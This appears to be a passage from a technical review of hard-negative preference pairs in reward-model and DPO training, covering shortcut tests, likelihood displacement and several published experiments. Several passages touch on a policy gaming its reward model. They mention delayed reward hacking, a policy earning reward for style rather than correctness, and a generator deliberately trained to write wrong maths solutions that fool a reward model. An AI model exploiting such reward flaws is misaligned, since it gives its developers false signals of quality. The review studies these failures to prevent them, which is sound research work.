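Hard negatives account for most of the gain on the hard tests, but hard positives add 1.7 points on natural data. That difference is unlikely to be noise, since each row has five training runs with a spread of 0.1 to 0.2 points. Hard positives may help because word overlap still predicts the label when only the negatives are hard. In that case, the overlap figures show that the correct statement shares more words with the opinion than the wrong one does.

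When the positive and negative examples are both hard, word overlap points to the wrong statement, which could teach the encoder to avoid shared wording. Blair and colleagues prove that training on such examples favours less reliance on wording. They also prove that the loss is still falling when that reliance reaches zero, so the best fit to the training examples puts a negative weight on shared wording. They therefore stop training early, after 46 steps on 750 examples, which limits the risk but does not remove the incentive to avoid shared wording. Mining a length-biased model's errors carries the same risk of overcorrection.

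For a reward model, a hard positive would be a good response in a style that the model underrates, such as a correct answer in one plain sentence. Pairing it with a long, formatted wrong answer would teach the model not to rely on formatting. A dataset with only such pairs would teach the model to prefer plain answers, so the dataset would also need pairs in which a formatted correct answer is preferred to a plain wrong one.

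### Five tests for shortcuts

Developers can run the length and source tests on the data before training. The other three tests need a trained reward model and a baseline trained without the new hard negatives. The limits in the table are judgement calls, and each comparison needs a few hundred pairs to be informative.

| Test | Procedure | Stop training if |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Predict which response is chosen from the difference in length, on held-out pairs from the final training mix | Length predicts the label better than in the original data, or the shorter response now wins in more than 55% of pairs |
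| Source | Train a small classifier to identify which model or procedure wrote each response, and count how often each source is chosen | The classifier is right more than 60% of the time on balanced data, and one source loses more than 60% of its comparisons with others |
| Style swap | Give each wrong answer the correct answer's style and vice versa, without changing the content | Swapping styles costs more accuracy than it does for the baseline, or clearly improves accuracy |
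| Held-out generator | Leave out all negatives from one generator and test the model on them | The model does no better on them than the baseline |
| Accuracy by feature | Report accuracy separately by relative length, formatting, refusals and source | Any group falls more than two standard errors below the baseline |

In the example with 1,000 pairs, adding a second copy of all 400 errors would make the dataset fail the length test, because the shorter response would win in 800 of 1,400 pairs, or 57%. Adding a second copy of only 200 errors would make the shorter and longer responses win equally often.

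A source is a problem only if it is recognisable and supplies unequal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, so the source test checks for both. After training, the developer can also have the generator rewrite correct answers as it did to make the negatives, but without inserting an error, and compare the reward model's scores for each original and its rewrite. If the model scores the original higher in more than 55% of 400 such pairs, it has probably learned to penalise the generator's style, provided that the rewrites are as good as the originals.

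RM-Bench's style grid already provides a style swap test. Length-only reweighting, which scores 46.3 on easy and 72.0 on hard, would fail this test because it scores plain answers higher, even though its hard score alone looks like a large improvement.

Blair and colleagues got reassuring results when they tested encoders on examples from a held-out generator. On hard tests written by GPT-4o, encoders scored 79.9% when trained on examples from either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and 80.3% when trained on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their data, one model wrote both the positive and the negative for each opinion, so the source never predicted the label. The test would be harder to pass with data that pairs edited negatives with unedited answers, because signs of editing could then predict the label.

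Measuring accuracy by feature can reveal problems that an average hides. With patterning's simple target, overall RM-Bench accuracy fell by only half a point, but accuracy on the easy split for harmless safety prompts fell by 44 points.

### Whether matching on style is enough

Hard negatives may themselves reduce the learning of shortcuts if the rejected response matches the chosen one in style. The mathematics partly supports this. A pair changes the score layer only along the difference between the vectors of its two responses. If the responses have the same length and formatting, and the vectors reflect that, the pair cannot increase the weight on length or formatting.

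The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, a set of pairs designed to counter style bias in reward models. Wang and colleagues estimate that giving these pairs more weight raises the loss on the easy split and lowers it on the hard split for every kind of RM-Bench prompt except code. We would expect this pattern from data that makes a model less dependent on style.

However, a matched pair cannot reduce the weight on style at the score layer either. In the toy scorer used to explain RM-Bench, correct content added 1.0 to the margin and each step up in style added 0.8. Suppose training on matched pairs raises the value of content to 2.0 and leaves the value of style at 0.8. The hard score would rise from 48 to 71, but a policy trained against this reward model would still earn 0.8 for each step up in style.

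Robinson and colleagues' proof that networks ignore features shared by positives and negatives doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss. It concerns a loss with a term that rewards spreading vectors evenly across a sphere, which the Bradley-Terry loss lacks. If the result did carry over, reward models would also ignore useful qualities that both responses share, such as staying on topic.

Matching also covers only the features the developer thinks to measure. Two responses with equal length and formatting may still differ in their use of contractions or stock phrases. And some differences in style follow from differences in quality. An unnecessary refusal is usually much shorter than a helpful answer, so requiring equal lengths would exclude most examples of that mistake from the dataset.

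Negatives that match the correct answer's style can keep a shortcut from getting stronger, but removing a shortcut the model has already learned requires pairs whose answers differ in style. The two answers in these pairs can be equally good, or the correct answer can be in the plain style about as often as in the rich one.

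## Whether hard negatives improve the trained policy

A hard pair can affect a policy in two ways. It can train a reward model whose scores then guide Best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, or it can train the policy directly through DPO or a similar loss. Results for one method don't establish whether the other works, because a reward model only has to score the two responses correctly, whereas a DPO update also changes how likely the policy is to write each of them. That change can seriously harm the policy when the two responses are nearly alike.

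### Accuracy and the strength of the training signal

Pairwise accuracy counts correct rankings, and Best-of-N sampling depends only on ranking too. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences. Take a policy that chooses among a few possible responses and has an adjustable logit for each one (a raw number that the softmax function turns into a probability). The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of response $i$ is

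$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the response's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. If the reward model gives every response nearly the same score, all these gradients are close to zero, even when the ranking is perfect.

In an invented case, the policy gives four responses a probability of 25% each.

| Response | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
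|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.03 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| C | 1 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%. One gradient step of size 1 using model 1's scores raises A's probability to 25.1% and the average true quality from 1.5 to 1.503. The same step using model 2's scores raises them to 36.8% and 1.79. The variance of the scores is 0.000125 for model 1 and 1.17 for model 2.

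Longer training would not close the gap, because RLHF usually penalizes moving away from the reference model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, A's probability is 29% under model 1 and almost 100% under model 2.

A developer could multiply all of model 1's scores by 100, and some algorithms standardise the scores for each prompt automatically. But a single multiplier doesn't help if the scores are too close on some prompts and far apart on others, and standardising scores that are nearly tied magnifies any noise in them. High variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. If model 2 had given its 3.0 to D instead of A, the same large step would have made the worst response more common.

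Best-of-N sampling reverses the comparison between the two models when the samples include B and C but not A, because model 1 then picks B and model 2 picks C. NormBT's better Best-of-N selections are therefore weak evidence about how it would do in reinforcement learning.

The policy experiments described earlier also suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the policy will perform. Chen and colleagues' contrastive reward models were almost equally accurate, yet the policies trained against them performed very differently on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Adv-RM barely changed the RewardBench average but delayed reward hacking considerably. Both experiments changed the training data or procedure in several ways, so neither shows what caused the difference. *MARS* comes closest to isolating the effect of selection by margin, and its policies gained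 little.

A reward model that ranks ordinary pairs accurately can still be exploited. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for maths that ranked 98.9% of 14,181 pairs correctly. They then trained a generator to write wrong solutions that this reward model would score highly. In one example, the generator's wrong solution scored 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. The experiment shows that such errors exist, but not how often a normal policy would find them, because the generator, unlike a normal policy, earned extra reward for wrong answers. On a separate set of pairs from the MATH-500 benchmark, the reward model ranked 81.4% correctly.

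Whether hard negatives improve the trained policy depends on whether training on them makes the reward model rank the policy's own responses correctly and score them further apart. This depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Late in training, a policy may write responses so similar that their vectors nearly coincide, and the margins between their scores must then be small, however accurate the reward model is on benchmarks.

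### Why a close pair can backfire in DPO

DPO trains the policy to increase $\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)$. This difference can grow while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also drops. Since probabilities must sum to 1, other responses become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

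The mechanism is easiest to see when each response is a single token. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector $h$ and gives token $z$ the logit $w_z \cdot h$, where $w_z$ is that token's own vector. The two log-probabilities share a normalising term, which cancels:

$$\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x) = (w_c - w_r) \cdot h$$

A training step therefore moves $h$ along $w_c - w_r$ and changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to $w_z \cdot (w_c - w_r)$. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, subtracting them removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

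Suppose the preferred response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", and the tokens differ only along one axis, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives 1 − 2 = −1, so training pushes $h$ down this axis. With the starting probabilities shown, moving $h$ down by a total of 2 has the following effect.

| Token | Position | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
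|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 0.10 | +2 | 0.864 |
| No | 1 | 0.85 | −2 | 0.135 |
| Never | 2 | 0.05 | −4 | 0.001 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the model now answers "Yes" 86% of the time.

Razin and colleagues found much the same behavior in three real models, which they trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" and "No", the probability went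 mostly to variants of the chosen token, such as lowercase "yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

A higher score means the chosen response's probability is more likely to fall. Response length affects the score because the formula uses sums rather than averages. A pair of identical responses scores 0, but if the rejected response's sum points in the same direction as the chosen response's and has 1.5 times its magnitude, the pair scores $0.5\|H_c\|^2$.

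The effect also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability.

A reward model trained on the same pairs would not have this problem, because its scores for different responses don't have to add up to a fixed total. When two responses have nearly the same vector, the main problem with the ordinary reward-model loss is that it changes the model too little.

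### How large the gap should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, offer the most controlled evidence on DPO, because they vary the rejected response while keeping the chosen one fixed. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the policy and scored them with ArmoRM, a public reward model. They kept seven: the highest and lowest scorers, and the ones nearest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven, for each of four starting models.

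The policies were tested on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the win rate was 34.63% when the rejected response was at $\mu + \sigma$ and 48.18% when it was at $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu + \sigma$ are the 98th and 84th percentiles.

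A larger run with 400 samples per prompt shows the shape of the relationship. The cells are length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Highest scorer chosen | Response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

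Anything from an average response to a clearly poor one works about equally well, and the results get worse at both ends. The narrowest pairs are the worst, but even they seem to help, since the model scored 23.75 before training. (The table with the 400-sample results prints 16.58 for the untrained model, a figure that belongs to a different model elsewhere in the paper.)

Training loss hardly fell on the narrowest pairs, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as underfitting. The widest pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best policy, which they interpret as overfitting to outliers. They recommend using the lowest scorer of five random samples as the rejected response, to approximate $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, but the plateau in the table suggests that this discrepancy makes little difference.

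Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, favours rejected responses whose scores are close to the chosen one's. For each prompt in two preference datasets, they generated 100 more responses and scored them with a Skywork reward model. Training then draws one rejected response at a time, with a probability of

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

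where $r_i$ is the response's score and $\gamma$ controls the preference for high scorers. With rejected scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, a $\gamma$ of 5 picks the hardest response 80% of the time. But in the experiments $\gamma$ rises in steps from −5 to 5. At −5, the same formula picks the easiest response 86% of the time and the hardest only 3%. The policy therefore trains on easy negatives first and sees mostly hard ones only towards the end.

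The baseline, ordinary DPO, always paired the best response with the worst. Xiao and colleagues found that this pairing worked poorly with hundreds of samples, and that almost any less extreme rejected response did better. A gain for Hard Preference Sampling over this baseline would therefore be consistent with their results, but would not show that the hardest negatives are the best.

The size of that gain depends on the measure. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average implicit margin (the difference between the two responses' log ratios) rose from 0.349 with ordinary DPO to 2.723. But a separate reward model scored the two policies' responses at 0.431 and 0.430. Zou and colleagues also applied their sampling to four other losses and a second dataset, and the separate reward model's score never improved by more than 0.004.

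Zou and colleagues treat a larger implicit margin as a sign that the policy will produce fewer harmful responses. Likelihood displacement makes this inference unreliable. In the example with "No" and "Never", the log-ratio margin rose by 2 while the answer changed to "Yes". The new method's margin advantage also almost vanished when $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.25. At 0.25, the margins were −0.206 for ordinary DPO and −0.146 for the new method.

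The loss may account for some of the increase. One printed form multiplies the rejected term by the number of rejected responses. With 100 rejected responses, this is equivalent to requiring an extra gap of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, between the two scores. If the experiments kept this factor, it would widen margins even with random negatives.

Direct judgements of the responses were more favourable to the new policy. A 72-billion-parameter language model preferred it to ordinary DPO in 58.7% of comparisons on the Anthropic data and preferred ordinary DPO in 13.6%, with the rest tied. In a human study with 20 raters and 30 prompts, the new policy averaged 3.93 out of 5 and ordinary DPO averaged 3.82. The new policy may well be better, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the hard negatives, the easy-to-hard order and the changed loss.

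### Using hard pairs without their negatives

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that pairs with narrow rating gaps are bad for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the policy did on AlpacaEval 2.

MixDPO keeps the narrow pairs but changes the loss used on them. The policy first trains with DPO on the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then trains on the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the chosen response and doesn't use the rejected one. The results are therefore evidence that hard pairs contain useful chosen responses, but they don't show whether the negatives in those pairs are useful.

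| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 9.37 | 14.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.77 | 36.65 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 20.4 | 16.6 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.17 |

The policy lost nearly four points on Arena-Hard, so it did not improve on every benchmark. These win rates aren't comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues because the judges differ. The method is also sensitive to how many pairs receive SFT. When about half did, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.80, almost the same as before preference training.

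In a robustness test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that DPO received the hardest pairs and SFT the slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.42 to 8.72. This supports their view that the hardest pairs are poorly suited to DPO, although the test is not quite a controlled comparison because the swap changed the data for both stages.

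Pang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to likelihood displacement, but their measurements give reason to doubt this. Displacement comes from pairs that are close in the policy's representation, whereas MixDPO selects pairs that are close in rating. When they measured the distance between responses in UltraFeedback with a separate text encoder, pairs with similar ratings tended to be slightly further apart than the others. They also used CHES scores to filter out the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Keeping half the pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 6.16 and keeping 90% gave 8.13, both below ordinary DPO's 9.37. If displacement had been the main problem in this dataset, the filtering should have helped.

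The encoder's distances are not CHES scores, so this doesn't rule out displacement. A simpler possible explanation is that when a language model rates two responses almost equally, its preference between them may be close to random, and DPO would then be training on noise. This affects SFT less, because if two responses are about equally good, raising the probability of either does little harm.

### Convincing errors with known answers

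Maths problems with known answers avoid the labelling problem. Di and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fool their reward model, intending it to supply negatives for DPO. A solution earned the highest reward if its format was valid, its final answer was wrong, the reward model scored it highly, and a judge found its reasoning relevant and coherent. A correct solution earned only a small reward for coherence, and a solution with an invalid format received a penalty.

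Di and colleagues paired a correct solution from the target policy, as the chosen response, with one of the generator's wrong solutions, as the rejected response. The target policies had already been trained with reinforcement learning on maths. For comparison, they trained another set of policies on ordinary wrong solutions collected by sampling. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, five in maths and two in science. These are recalculated from the individual scores because the printed averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

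| Starting model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong solutions | Convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Policies trained with DPO on convincing errors scored 0.9 to 5.0 points higher than those trained on ordinary errors, but only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than the policy before DPO. The paper's headline figure is a 2.03-point improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but this matches the gap to a different baseline, the 7B model fine-tuned on wrong reasoning. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, the 7B model's score rose from 11.0% to 14.7% after DPO, or about one more problem solved per attempt, but its scores on two other maths benchmarks fell.

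The ablation is more informative. It applied DPO to the original 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 33.28 on the five maths benchmarks. The complete method raised this to 34.53. When the generator no longer had to give wrong answers, the policy scored 26.99, 7.5 points below the complete method, because some of the "rejected" solutions were correct. When the answers had to be wrong but no longer had to score well with the reward model, the rejected solutions were less plausible and the policy scored 32.32, 2.2 points below the complete method. Both results were worse than the original model's.

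Even here, the negatives and the chosen solutions came from different models. The policy could have lowered the loss partly by avoiding the style of the model that wrote the negatives, as a reward model can when all its negatives come from one source.

### Hardness, label quality, loss and task

Most of the disagreement between these four sets of experiments is easier to understand once their designs are side by side.

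| Study | A rejected response is hard if | What decides that it is worse | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | its score is close to the chosen one's | the same reward-model score | DPO |
| Zou and colleagues | its score is high for a rejected response | human labels and reward-model scores | DPO and similar losses, easy negatives first |
| Pang and colleagues | its rating is close to the chosen one's | the same rating | not used |
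| Di and colleagues | a reward model finds it convincing | a known final answer | DPO |

Different definitions of "hard" explain much of the difference in results. Xiao and Pang each use one number both to label a pair and to measure its difficulty, so a hard pair is by definition one where the judge saw little difference. Di's hard negatives are certainly wrong, and are close only in the reward model's scores. The results are therefore compatible, even though narrow pairs fail in the first two studies and convincing errors succeed in the last.

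It is harder to tell how much of the failure comes from unreliable labels. Di's ablation shows that, at least in maths, the harm from wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of plausibility. But neither Xiao nor Pang had independent judges relabel the narrow pairs. A policy would struggle to fit either random labels or correct labels on responses it can barely distinguish, so the stalled training loss that Xiao and colleagues observed doesn't show which was the problem.

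The loss also matters, since the same UltraFeedback pairs were harmful under DPO and useful under SFT. Nobody has tested a loss that uses the rejected response while protecting the chosen one's probability, with training on close pairs whose labels have been verified. Pang and colleagues trained on all of UltraFeedback with three losses designed to limit displacement, and all three scored below ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but those runs included the doubtful labels.

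The effect of the task is unknown because the three studies with uncertain labels used chat or safety data, while the one with certain labels used maths. To separate the effects of task and label quality, a developer could write subtle errors into chat responses and have several people confirm that each edited version is worse. The developer could then train one policy directly on these pairs and another on equally well-verified pairs with obvious errors, keeping the prompts, chosen responses and loss the same. Training a reward model on each set, and then a policy against each reward model, would show whether hard negatives that help in direct training also help through a reward model.
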